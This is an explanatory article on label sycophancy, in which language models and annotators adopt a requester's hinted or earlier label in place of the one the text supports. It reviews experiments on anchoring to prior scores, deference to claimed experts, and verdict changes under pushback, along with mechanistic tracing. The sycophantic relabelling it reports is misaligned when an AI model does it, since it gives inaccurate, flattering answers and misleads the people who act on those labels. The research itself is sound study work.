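# Label sycophancy in annotation: how models and human labellers adopt a hinted label instead of the one the text supports

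## What label sycophancy is, and when a hint is legitimate evidence

Label sycophancy is the tendency to give the label the person asking seems to expect when the text supports a different one. It can arise wherever people or language models assign labels that someone else will act on, as with support tickets, medical notes, reports of abusive posts and training examples for other models.

Suppose a customer tells a software company that the export button has been grey since this morning but the old export page still works, and adds, "please fix it when you can". The company's written guidelines reserve "urgent" for faults that stop the customer's work and have no workaround, so this message is not urgent. A support manager pastes it into a language model and writes, "I suspect this is urgent, can you confirm?" The model labels the message urgent.

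The manager is the requester, the person or system that asks for a label and may reveal which one it expects. The model is the labeller, though a human annotator could do the same job. "Not urgent" is the supported label, the one the text justifies under the written guidelines, regardless of what the requester expects. The manager's suspicion is a hint, meaning something shown with the item that points to a label but isn't part of the evidence the guidelines allow. A neutral prompt leaves out the suspicion and asks only which of the two labels applies, which makes it possible to check for sycophancy. If the labeller reliably answers "not urgent" to the neutral prompt and "urgent" when the suspicion is included, the suspicion changed the label, because the text about the export button is the same in both prompts.

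### Where hints come from

The most obvious source of a hint is the requester's opinion, which need not be stated outright. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, also count leading questions, claims of expertise, appeals to authority and pushback against an earlier answer. The opinion's value as evidence depends on how the requester formed it. A manager who has just heard from the customer by phone that tonight's payroll depends on the export knows something the labeller doesn't. But a manager who only skimmed the same three sentences as the labeller might type exactly the same words, and then the opinion adds no information.

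Hints also come from earlier labels. A colleague, a previous model, a rules engine or the priority field on a web form can each leave a label on the message where the next labeller sees it. That label can influence the next labeller even if nobody is hoping for agreement, and even if it is a default that no one chose. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that scores shifted in seven of eight models when the prompt included metadata about an earlier score.

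It is harder to tell whether a claim about the label is legitimate evidence when the claim is part of the text being labelled. Suppose the customer's subject line is "URGENT!!!" and the body is unchanged. Ignoring the subject line seems wrong because labellers are supposed to read the customer's words, but it asserts the label without giving a reason. The guideline writers have to decide how to treat it. They might tell labellers to consider only the consequences the customer describes, to use the customer's own assessment as a tie-breaker, or to take it at face value. If they decide that the assessment counts, it is evidence and no longer a hint. If they don't decide, two careful labellers can disagree about the message without either being sycophantic.

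### When moving towards a hint is rational

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a rational agent treats another person's belief as evidence, so a model that moves towards a user's view has not necessarily done anything wrong. Bayes' rule determines how far the model should move, by combining how likely a claim was beforehand with how much more often the evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false.

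Some invented numbers for the subject line. Say 10% of messages to the support desk are urgent. Senders write "urgent" in 90% of the urgent messages and in 60% of the others, because everyone wants their ticket read. Out of 1,000 messages, 100 are urgent and 90 of those carry the word. The other 900 are not urgent, and 540 of those carry it too. So 630 messages have the word and 90 of them are urgent, which is one in seven:

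P(urgent | word) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%

The likelihood ratio, 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, gives the same result more quickly. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 1.5 gives odds of 1 to 6. The word is real evidence, but it only raises the probability from 10% to about 14%. A hint would need a ratio of 9 to raise it from 10% to even odds. A labeller that switches from "not urgent" to "urgent" on the word alone, because it now thinks "urgent" is the more likely answer, has treated weak evidence as strong.

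The ratio has to measure what the hint adds to the text. Suppose that reading about the working old page lowers the probability that the message is urgent to 2%. If the word "urgent" still has a ratio of 1.5 among messages like that, it raises the probability to 3%. The suspicion of a manager who has only read the same message adds close to nothing, since the labeller already has everything the suspicion is based on. But if managers who have made the phone call voice a suspicion in 80% of the urgent cases and 4% of the others, the ratio is 20, and the probability rises from 2% to 29%. It is rational to update that much, although "not urgent" is still the more likely label.

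All this assumes that the labeller's job is to judge what is most likely given all the evidence. Often the job is only to judge what the text supports, which depends on the message and the guidelines and not on the phone call. Staff deciding whom to ring first probably need the broader judgement, and there even a weak hint can matter. If missing an urgent message is seven times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile at any probability above 12.5%, and the rise from 10% to 14% crosses that threshold. But that is a decision about what to do, and it already weighs the harm of each error. A label meant for a dataset, an audit or a second opinion records what the text supports, or at least the people who use it later will assume it does.

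When a labeller answers the broader question without saying so, a later step is liable to count the hint again. Suppose the labeller lets the word "urgent" raise its estimate to 14% and passes that estimate to a scheduling program, which also scans the subject line and adds its own weight for the word. The ratio of 1.5 is then applied twice, which raises the odds to 1 to 4, or 20%, when the evidence supports 14%.

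The problem is worse if the labeller repeats the hint. Suppose the manager starts at 14% and believes that the labeller answers "urgent" for 80% of urgent messages and 10% of the rest, a ratio of 8. A confirmation then takes the manager to 57%. But if the labeller answers "urgent" whenever the manager suspects urgency, the manager would get that answer whether or not the message was urgent. The true ratio is therefore 1, and the manager should have stayed at 14%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyses the equivalent error in conversation: a user states a hypothesis, the chatbot replies with examples picked to fit it, and the user updates as though the examples were an independent sample of the world. In this account, even a perfect Bayesian with no wishful thinking goes wrong by assuming that the examples are independent.

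### What researchers mean by sycophancy

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares training a model on human approval to an eight-year-old heir choosing an adult to run the family company. The child may pick a sycophant, who does whatever pleases the child in the short term, and training might produce a model that behaves the same way. Perez and colleagues made this an empirical topic in 2022, when they found that larger language models more often repeated back a user's preferred answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) supplied what became a standard definition, responses that match the user's beliefs rather than truthful ones, and looked for the cause in training. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one a rater preferred. They use these pairs to train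 a reward model to score responses, then use its scores to train another model. Responses that match the user's views tend to win the comparisons, all else equal.

Much of the research since then has counted how often models agree with the user or switch towards the user's view, but agreement is often correct. Several groups in 2026 therefore proposed defining sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. Li and colleagues set three conditions: the user supplies a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift damages "epistemic integrity", for instance by dropping a needed correction or expressing more certainty than the evidence allows. The export message meets all three, because the manager asks a leading question and the model changes the label, disregarding the working old page to do so. In a pilot with 48 items and three annotators, agreement on the final verdict was moderate (a Krippendorff's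 alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Annotators agreed least on whether there was a cue at all (0.46). A labelling experiment avoids that difficulty because the experimenter supplies the cue.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy as giving a user's assertion more weight than its evidence warrants, with Bayes' rule as the ideal for comparison. They judge the weight by the support available at the time, whatever the right answer turns out to be. A labeller that copies an unsupported hint therefore makes the same mistake even when the hint is right. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a stated opinion deserves in ordinary conversation, which depends on the stakes and the system's intended role. Labelling is easier because written guidelines can fix the weight in advance, and can set it at zero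 for a requester's suspicion.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) offers a graded version of the idea. It estimates how far the belief expressed in a model's answer moves as the belief expressed in the user's prompt moves, after screening out prompts that bring new evidence. Both beliefs are measured in log-odds, the scale on which Bayesian evidence adds up, and a score of 20 means that the answer moves about a fifth as far as the user. In August 2026, flagship models scored from roughly zero (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2) when users were discussing a claim. When users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, the range was 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5 scored 19. The study kept only tasks where accuracy clearly mattered, so these higher scores don't just reflect models following instructions. None of the tasks was a labelling study, but a request for a label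 is closer to an assigned task than to a discussion, so the higher range is the more worrying one here.

Other proposals change how responses are graded. *SycoDrift*, the evaluation in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), marks each user claim for validity, stakes and openness, so that the grader can separate appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a growing distinction between substantive sycophancy, where the judgement shifts, and social sycophancy, where it need not. A model that thanks the manager for a thoughtful question and then answers "not urgent" is being polite, and its label is still correct. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) objects to single scores because two models can agree with users equally often for different reasons and need different fixes.

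Researchers have not agreed on what counts as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 papers by whether the model defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or implicitly. Open capitulation on a checkable claim accounted for 44 papers. Only 11 covered the implicit version, which includes responses to leading questions. They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after pushback had the highest average rating, 2.1, while agreeing with a user who has the facts right averaged about −0.6. The averages were stable, but individual experts differed a great deal in how they rated each behaviour. That disagreement is tolerable for label sycophancy because its central case, abandoning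 a right answer for a wrong one, is the behaviour the experts rated most sycophantic on average.

In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that the word "sycophancy" implies seeking approval, which the usual experiments never test, and suggest more neutral terms such as "agreeableness bias". Shapira and colleagues did test something close to approval-seeking. They gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong option. The models followed the claim most often when it came from an apparently credible outside source, less often when it came from the user, and least often when it came from a neutral third party. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. Most of the effect therefore looks like ordinary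 updating on whatever is in the prompt, with too much weight on unsupported assertions, plus some extra weight for the user.

To separate sycophancy from reasonable updating, Atwell and colleagues ask the same question with no opinion, with an opinion attributed to an unnamed third party, and with that opinion attributed to the user. They count only the further shift between the last two as sycophancy. This is a sensible control for a study of flattery, but it leaves out shifts that a labelling pipeline should count. A label that changed because of an unnamed colleague's opinion is just as wrong under the guidelines as one that changed to please the manager.

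### Anchoring, acquiescence and ordinary error

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to shift towards an earlier value, regardless of who supplied that value or why. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) takes the definition from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 work on human judgement, in which even an arbitrary starting number shifted later estimates towards it. If the web form sets every ticket to priority 2 and the labeller's scores drift towards 2, that is anchoring, even if everyone knows the 2 is a default. The same paper reviews 2026 results from Owusu and Feldman, who found that models with low confidence follow anchors even when their own answers are accurate. For that reason, anchoring probably affects borderline messages most. When the hint is an earlier label, anchoring and sycophancy can produce the same wrong answer, and telling them apart requires varying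 who supposedly gave the label and whether that person is the one asking.

Acquiescence is a tendency to answer yes to a question regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its size in human surveys, and tests for it in five language models using questions about legal texts. In English, rewording a neutral choice between two options as a yes/no question increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. In four of the five models, "no" also became more common when the question was "Do you disagree that…?", where "no" means agreement. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the direction may not hold for current ones. The results do show that the form of a question can push the answer in the opposite direction from the requester's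 opinion. "I suspect this is urgent, can you confirm?" contains both an opinion and a yes/no question. "I suspect this is urgent. Which label applies, urgent or not urgent?" keeps the opinion and drops the yes/no form, while "Is this message urgent?" keeps the yes/no form and mostly drops the opinion.

Ordinary labelling errors occur even without a hint. A labeller that overlooks the sentence about the old page will also answer "urgent" to the neutral prompt, so removing the manager's suspicion won't help. These errors may run in both directions and partly cancel in a monthly count of urgent tickets. Sycophantic errors favour the label the requester already expected, so if a manager tends to suspect that tickets are urgent, the team's count will seem to confirm it.

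## How an earlier or suggested label in the prompt changes a model's answer

When a ticket is reviewed again, the software often sends the old label along with the text. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues at Infobip, a business messaging company, measured the effect of doing this. They ran one experiment on grading texts and another on labelling messages.

### An earlier score

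In the grading experiment, eight models scored 20 short texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Five texts each came from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Each text appeared unchanged under three conditions. The first prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. The second also described the text as a revision. The third added an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark to imitate a workflow where only rejected texts come back. The prior score therefore carried no information about the text's quality, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

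Each model graded each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the prompts that had a prior score with the prompts that had no metadata.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
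| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The average score fell for every model, and the 95% interval for the change lies below zero for all but Llama-3.1-8B. The two increases in the last column are within the margin of error. Gemma-2-9B's average barely moved, but its pass rate fell by 5.7 points, because a small drop is enough to fail a text that sits just above the pass mark. A similarly small shift could change the label on a borderline ticket. Scores for code review fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with roughly 0.3 for the other three kinds of text. Because the experiment used only 20 texts, its results are much less precise for texts outside that set.

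Scores close to 5 have little room to rise, which could exaggerate the fall. But among the 60 combinations of model and text that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 without metadata, 50 still fell, and the average change over all 60 was −0.23. The experiment can't show whether a high earlier score raises the next one, because every earlier score was below 4.

If the models were treating the prior score as evidence, a 1.0 should lower the new score much more than a 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1, which can report the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word, here a digit). For one creative-writing text, the probability that the score began with a 5 was 93% without metadata. With metadata, the probability that it began with a 4 was practically 100%, and this barely changed whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The average score was 5.00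 without metadata, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned only a revision, and 4.36 with a prior score.

On that text, the presence of an earlier score mattered far more than its size, which looks more like an on/off response than a weighing of evidence. But the researchers picked the text because the effect on it was strong. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the pattern on its own test, and two larger Llama models did not show it. Size did matter on a different text, the summary the researchers used to test remedies, where each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27.

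### A wrong label on 441 messages

The labelling experiment used 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each one as compliant, "drifting" or prohibited. An older classifier, built on Llama-3-8B, had got 219 right and 222 wrong. The researchers had GPT-4.1 label the messages, with and without a label in the metadata.

GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 messages that the classifier had mislabelled (21.6%) when it saw no earlier label, and 25 (11.3%) when the metadata showed the classifier's wrong label. Mentioning only a revision made little difference, with 51 corrected. GPT-4.1 gave the classifier's wrong label to 146 of the messages without having seen it, and to 181 after seeing it. Most of the agreement between the two models therefore came from making the same mistake independently, and someone who had only the labels GPT-4.1 gave after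 seeing the classifier's could not identify the 35 extra cases.

For the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers showed one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random. Accuracy fell from 76.3% (167 correct labels) to 68.5% (150). Of the 167 messages labelled correctly without the hint, 17 (10.2%) changed to the wrong label shown. The harmful flip rate, the share of labels correct without the hint that become wrong with it, is therefore at least 10.2%, since the 17 exclude any that changed to the other wrong label.

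Some of the 17 might have changed if GPT-4.1 had simply labelled the messages again, but random changes wouldn't favour the label shown, and the number of messages that received it rose from 25 to 41 out of 219. Kapetanovic and colleagues don't credit the whole effect to the label, because the metadata also included an attempt number. A general loss of accuracy from the extra metadata probably doesn't explain the result, since it should have spread the new errors over both wrong labels. The number of messages that received neither the correct label nor the one shown only rose from 27 to 28.

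The extra agreement was 16 percentage points for the classifier's real mistakes and 7 points for the random labels. The likely reason is that a real mistake is usually plausible, whereas a random label can be obviously wrong. However, the two groups contain different messages, and other differences between them could explain the gap. If plausibility is the reason, this is a problem for relabelling projects, whose purpose is to catch plausible mistakes.

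These percentages may not hold for other tasks. The messages come from one company, and the only model tested on them was GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. GPT-4.1 was also bad at this task. Without a hint, it labelled 215 of the 441 messages correctly across the two groups, slightly fewer than the classifier whose work it was redoing. Owusu and Feldman found that models follow anchors more readily when they are unsure, which suggests that the effect would be smaller with clearer categories.

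In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), by contrast, false labels had almost no influence on the outcomes language-model judges reached under a plain prompt. Under a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks for reasoning before the answer, some judges followed the false labels, and Qwen2.5-7B did so nearly every time.

### Asking for reasoning, or for the label to be ignored

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two additions to GPT-4.1's prompt. One was an instruction to go through the criteria step by step before deciding. The other was a warning that the metadata was for tracking only and must not influence the model's judgement. Each cell below gives the result without an earlier score or label, then the result with one.

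| Test | No addition | Step-by-step reasoning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for one summary | 4.25 → 3.82 | 4.46 → 3.83 | 4.50 → 4.04 |
| Classifier's mistakes corrected (222 messages) | 21.6% → 11.3% | 36.9% → 22.5% | 29.7% → 22.5% |
| Accuracy with a random wrong label (219 messages) | 76.3% → 68.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% | 74.4% → 74.4% |

On the summary, neither reasoning nor the warning narrowed the gap between GPT-4.1's scores with and without metadata. Reasoning raised only the score without metadata, so the gap grew from 0.43 to 0.63. The warning raised both scores by about the same amount, leaving a gap of 0.46. A team that tested the warning only on prompts with metadata would have seen the score rise by 0.23 and concluded that the warning worked.

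The warning worked on average for messages shown with a random wrong label. Accuracy stayed the same, though the 95% interval includes a loss of up to 5 points, and only 7 of 163 correct labels changed to the one shown. The warning helped less on the classifier's real mistakes, where seeing the old label still lowered the share corrected by 7 points.

Reasoning mostly changed how GPT-4.1 labelled messages in general, and it is unclear from these data whether it also made the model less dependent on the hint. When the model was shown the classifier's wrong label, reasoning doubled its correction rate from 11.3% to 22.5%. But reasoning raised the rate even more when no label was shown, and showing the label still lowered the correction rate by 14 points. On the other 219 messages, reasoning lowered accuracy by 8 points without a hint, and 20 of the 149 labels that were still correct changed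 to the wrong label when it was shown.

The warning worked better on labels than on scores, possibly because signs of a failed earlier attempt affect scores more than labels. On the summary, the warning cut the increase of 0.27 per point of prior score to roughly zero, but the score still fell whatever the prior score was. Perhaps any such sign makes the model grade more strictly. Strictness lowers a score but doesn't favour one wrong category over another, so most of the hint's influence in the labelling test would come from the label's value, which the warning seems able to suppress. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a single summary is weak evidence for comparing scores with labels.

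### When somebody asserts the answer

In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni tested a more explicit hint than a metadata field, in question answering rather than classification. They asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice exam questions twice, once neutrally and once with a supposed expert vouching for a wrong option. On medical questions, for example, the expert was a physician with years of clinical practice. The share of answers that matched the wrong option ranged from 4% for GPT-5 to 94% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It was 80% for GPT-4 and 10% for GPT-4.1.

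That share includes questions where the model had already picked the same wrong option without the hint, which account for 83 of GPT-4.1's 133 matches. Only 31 of GPT-4.1's roughly 1,010 correct answers changed to the expert's option, about 3%, compared with 74% of GPT-4's correct answers. At Infobip, a line of metadata changed 10% of GPT-4.1's correct labels to the suggested label. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a low score on an exam-style sycophancy test is weak evidence that a model will resist suggested labels. A model may already know the answers to exam questions, and GPT-4.1 got 78% of them right unaided, against 49% of the compliance messages. On 100 open-ended graduate-level science questions, where it got 45% right unaided, it adopted the false claim 27% of the time.

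*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested whether nine models would change their classifications when challenged. Across 14 tasks, the models judged whether texts were safe, toxic or written by AI, or how far answers to political questions hedged or refused. The first challenge changed 14% of yes/no verdicts when the researchers expressed mild doubt, 19% when they gave a counterargument, 22% when they claimed expert authority and 32% when they invented a panel of three reviewers who all disagreed with the model. Verdicts on a five-point scale changed less often, between 0.5% and 22% of the time, partly because only changes of at least two points counted.

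Trivial changes to the prompt, such as repeating it, adding random characters or swapping the order of two arguments, changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. This is close to what labelling teams would call a noise floor, the share of labels that change when the same neutral prompt is run again. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest figure at 2%, changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained challenge. When another model made up fresh arguments over ten turns, between 62% and 91% of verdicts changed, depending on the task.

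Between 56% and 63% of the verdict changes that followed a scripted challenge moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of those that followed the improvised arguments. The researchers always argued against the model's verdict, right or wrong, so a model that gave in at random would lose correct answers in proportion to how many it had. If 60% of its yes/no verdicts were correct, 60% of its changes would be harmful. Telling whether the models gave in more readily when they were wrong therefore requires knowing how often their first verdicts were right. The study also concentrated on hard cases. On an unselected sample from one of the datasets, the share of verdicts that changed after a scripted challenge was 5 to 13 percentage points lower.

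*Jagged Judges* challenged models after they had given a label, for example by having a manager dispute it. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) tested softer cues included in the request itself. They gave nine open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same items in eight wordings. Six wordings added a cue such as confidence, distress or a need for reassurance, and one told the model to judge independently. Two of the three datasets call for a binary label. In one, the model must decide whether to agree with a statement that rests on an unsupported assumption. In the other, it must decide whether the writer of a post is in the wrong, using posts whose writers an online community had judged to be in the wrong. The third dataset consists of open-ended requests for advice.

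Asking for reassurance had the clearest effect. In a check on part of the data, it raised the share of answers siding with the user by 22 percentage points for the statements and 15 for the posts, and two paraphrases of the cue gave similar results. Distress had little effect on the statements and added 5 points on the posts. The instruction to judge independently lowered the share by 20 points on the statements and 4 on the posts. But Huang, Fu and Ren added that instruction to the neutral wording, so the result doesn't show that it cancels a cue. It may just make models disagree more often, including with users who are right. An answer that sides with the user also isn't necessarily a wrong label, because a community's verdict on a quarrel isn't firm ground truth.

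The apparent source of a hint can matter more than its wording. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), which used four-option questions, the model followed a user's direct assertion 44% of the time. It followed a jury's verdict at least 98% of the time when the verdict appeared in the output of a software tool. The tool channel doesn't explain the whole difference, because a jury also represents several voices, and the model still followed an unnamed jury outside the tool output 81% of the time. Labelling pipelines often deliver earlier labels as tool output or as fields from another system. If the result carries over, such a label could influence the model more than a manager's typed opinion.

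### Inside the model

A language model passes its prompt through a stack of layers. Within each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and the values at the last position after the final layer determine the next token. Researchers use activation patching to find where a hint takes effect. They run the model once without the hint and once with it, then copy the internal values at one point from the run without the hint into the run with it. If the model then gives its original answer, the values that were replaced carried the hint's effect.

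In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied patching to science questions that a model answered correctly until the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)". In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, patching began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options without stating an opinion, which also changes the letter the model should give. Patching then had no effect until layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. The user's opinion therefore takes effect about five layers before the model retrieves its answer, and steers the retrieval towards the wrong option.

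In Llama, a small set of attention heads carries the user's opinion, and disabling them removed most of the sycophantic answers while barely reducing accuracy on neutral questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, more heads were involved. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong option without using any of its words, so they are not merely copying a letter. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", just four of the ten stayed the same, and some of the heads specific to that case appeared to suppress the model's first answer. An earlier label and a sceptical follow-up question might therefore affect the answer through different mechanisms, and a fix for one might not work for the other.

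Earlier work had placed the effect in later layers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens, a technique that converts the values at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. The correct and sycophantic answers separated only in the later layers. Chen and colleagues found the same separation with the logit lens, and explain that the technique can't detect an opinion until the opinion has turned into a candidate answer.

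Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that a model in some sense still holds the correct answer when it gives the hinted one. The evidence is that, in three models with up to 8 billion parameters, many of the attention heads that matter most for sycophancy also matter most for lying. Chen and colleagues doubt this reading because Pandey found the heads by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones, which they think picks out heads that respond to truth and falsehood, whoever holds the opinion. In their own account, the opinion biases the retrieval from the start, so the model doesn't have to reach the correct answer first and then discard it.

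The layers where a numerical anchor takes effect seem to differ between models. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found anchoring on 22% to 61% of their questions, depending on the model. Using ten questions, they traced the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, found that the anchor mattered only before the middle layers, and concluded that anchoring is shallow. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* used 100 questions, each preceded by an irrelevant number from a slot machine, and also found the effect early in Llama, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen. Within each model, low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of their most important connections, and the connections identified with one kind of anchor accounted for most of the effect of the other. This makes it more likely that a high earlier score, which Kapetanovic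 and colleagues did not test, would pull the next score upwards. Further training to follow instructions changed which connections mattered, so a fix that targets them may need checking again after each update.

None of these experiments used a labelling task, and the models whose internals they examined have at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the models most companies would pick for difficult labelling. Evidence on confidence covers some larger models because it requires only output probabilities. In *PARROT*, the false expert lowered the probability GPT-4 gave to the correct answer by 0.51 on average and raised the probability of the expert's option by 0.69. For GPT-4.1, the changes were 0.01 and 0.02. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found that anchors shifted probability across the whole range of possible answers in six small models. But an estimate of how much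 the anchor's part of the prompt contributed to those probabilities sometimes moved in the opposite direction, so a shift in confidence does not reliably indicate the mechanism behind it.

Even on questions where GPT-4 kept its correct answer despite the expert, its stated probabilities became less accurate. If a pipeline sends low-confidence labels to a human, a hint could therefore change which tickets are reviewed without changing any labels.

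## How leading questions and suspected urgency shift urgency labels

A manager's "I suspect this is urgent" is a weaker hint than a recorded label or a panel of invented experts, but it can still change an urgency label, partly because the boundaries between urgency levels are unclear. A labeller who would never call a prohibited message compliant might still move a ticket from "this week" to "today". Even experts with written guidelines may accept more than one level. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), three physicians rated the urgency of 60 written medical cases on a four-level scale. They settled on a single level for 30 cases and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other 30.

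The two kinds of error also have unequal costs. Undertriage, assigning less urgency than a case warrants, can leave a company unable to pay its staff or a patient without treatment. Overtriage, assigning more, mostly wastes the time of whoever responds, though enough false alarms will delay the real emergencies. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, use standard decision theory to turn these costs into a threshold. If p is the probability that a ticket is urgent, the label "not urgent" has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. The label "urgent" has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. "Urgent" is therefore the cheaper label when

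p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, "urgent" is the less harmful label on average once the probability that a ticket is urgent exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. A hint as weak as the word "urgent" in a subject line can therefore change which label is better when misses are much more harmful, but it seldom does when the errors are equally harmful. At the ten-to-one ratio, wrongly changing one urgent ticket to "not urgent" does as much harm as ten mistakes in the other direction, so a single count of changed labels can hide most of the harm.

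A hint can also change the label without changing how likely the labeller thinks the ticket is to be urgent. The labeller might take the manager's suspicion as a sign that the manager is especially worried about missing an urgent ticket, and answer "urgent" out of caution.

### Four ways to ask about one ticket

The manager could ask about the grey export button in at least four ways.

| Wording | What it adds |
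|---|---|
| "Which label applies, urgent or not urgent?" | Nothing: this is the neutral choice |
| "Is this message urgent?" | Names only one label and asks for a yes or no |
| "Do you agree that this message is urgent?" | Also presents the label as a view to agree with |
| "I suspect this is urgent. Which label applies, urgent or not urgent?" | States the manager's belief but keeps the neutral choice |

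The manager's actual request combines a stated belief with a yes/no question. If these shift the labels in opposite directions, their effects could cancel out, and comparing the request with the neutral choice would show no effect.

Braun's experiment on acquiescence covers everything in the table except the stated belief. It used nine classification tasks built from legal documents, such as deciding whether a contract clause is valid or whether a statement is hearsay. Each question appeared in five wordings: a neutral choice, a plain yes/no question, "do you agree", "don't you agree" and "do you disagree". The table below shows the share of the 3,394 English questions on which each model picked the first option, such as "valid".

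| Model | "Valid or void?" | "Is it valid?" | "Do you agree it is valid?" | "Don't you agree it is valid?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 75% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 47% |

Asking for agreement seemed to increase it, but the yes/no format had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Compared with the plain yes/no question, "do you agree" raised the share by 1 to 8 percentage points and "don't you agree" raised it by 5 to 16. Compared with the neutral choice, "do you agree" lowered the share by 13 to 38 points, which could be misread as evidence that leading questions make models disagree. The "don't you agree" result is less reliable because, as Braun points out, a yes or no to that question can be ambiguous.

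In Braun's English tasks, switching from a neutral choice to a yes/no question raised the number of wrong "no" answers by 29% for GPT-4o and more than quadrupled it for Gemma. Correct "no" answers also increased, and whether accuracy rose or fell depended on which errors a model had been making before. If asking "Is this message urgent?" has the same effect, some of the extra "no" answers will be missed urgent tickets.

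Braun tried only one prompt for each wording, and GPT-4o and the other models are now old. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) points out that the questions also always run in one direction. Because Braun did not also ask "Is this clause void?", he could not separate a reluctance to agree from a preference for the word "no".

### Newer models and stated beliefs

In an ordinary yes/no question, the word "yes", its place in the list of answers and the verdict it expresses all go together. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied them independently over 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials, using ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The largest apparent yes/no biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. Several of the newest models looked consistent when Huang only reversed the question, but this hid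 a bias tied to the verdict itself. A labelling team that asks both "Is this urgent?" and "Is this routine?" could therefore still miss a bias.

Parikh's own experiment included a user who states a preference, which Braun left out. It asked 106 models about both options in 20 personal decisions, such as naming a cat or choosing between job offers. Agreement was 24 percentage points higher on average with "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" than with "Is Luna the better choice?", and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered agreement by 7 points on average. Older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?", while newer ones tended to agree less. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had settled on an option.

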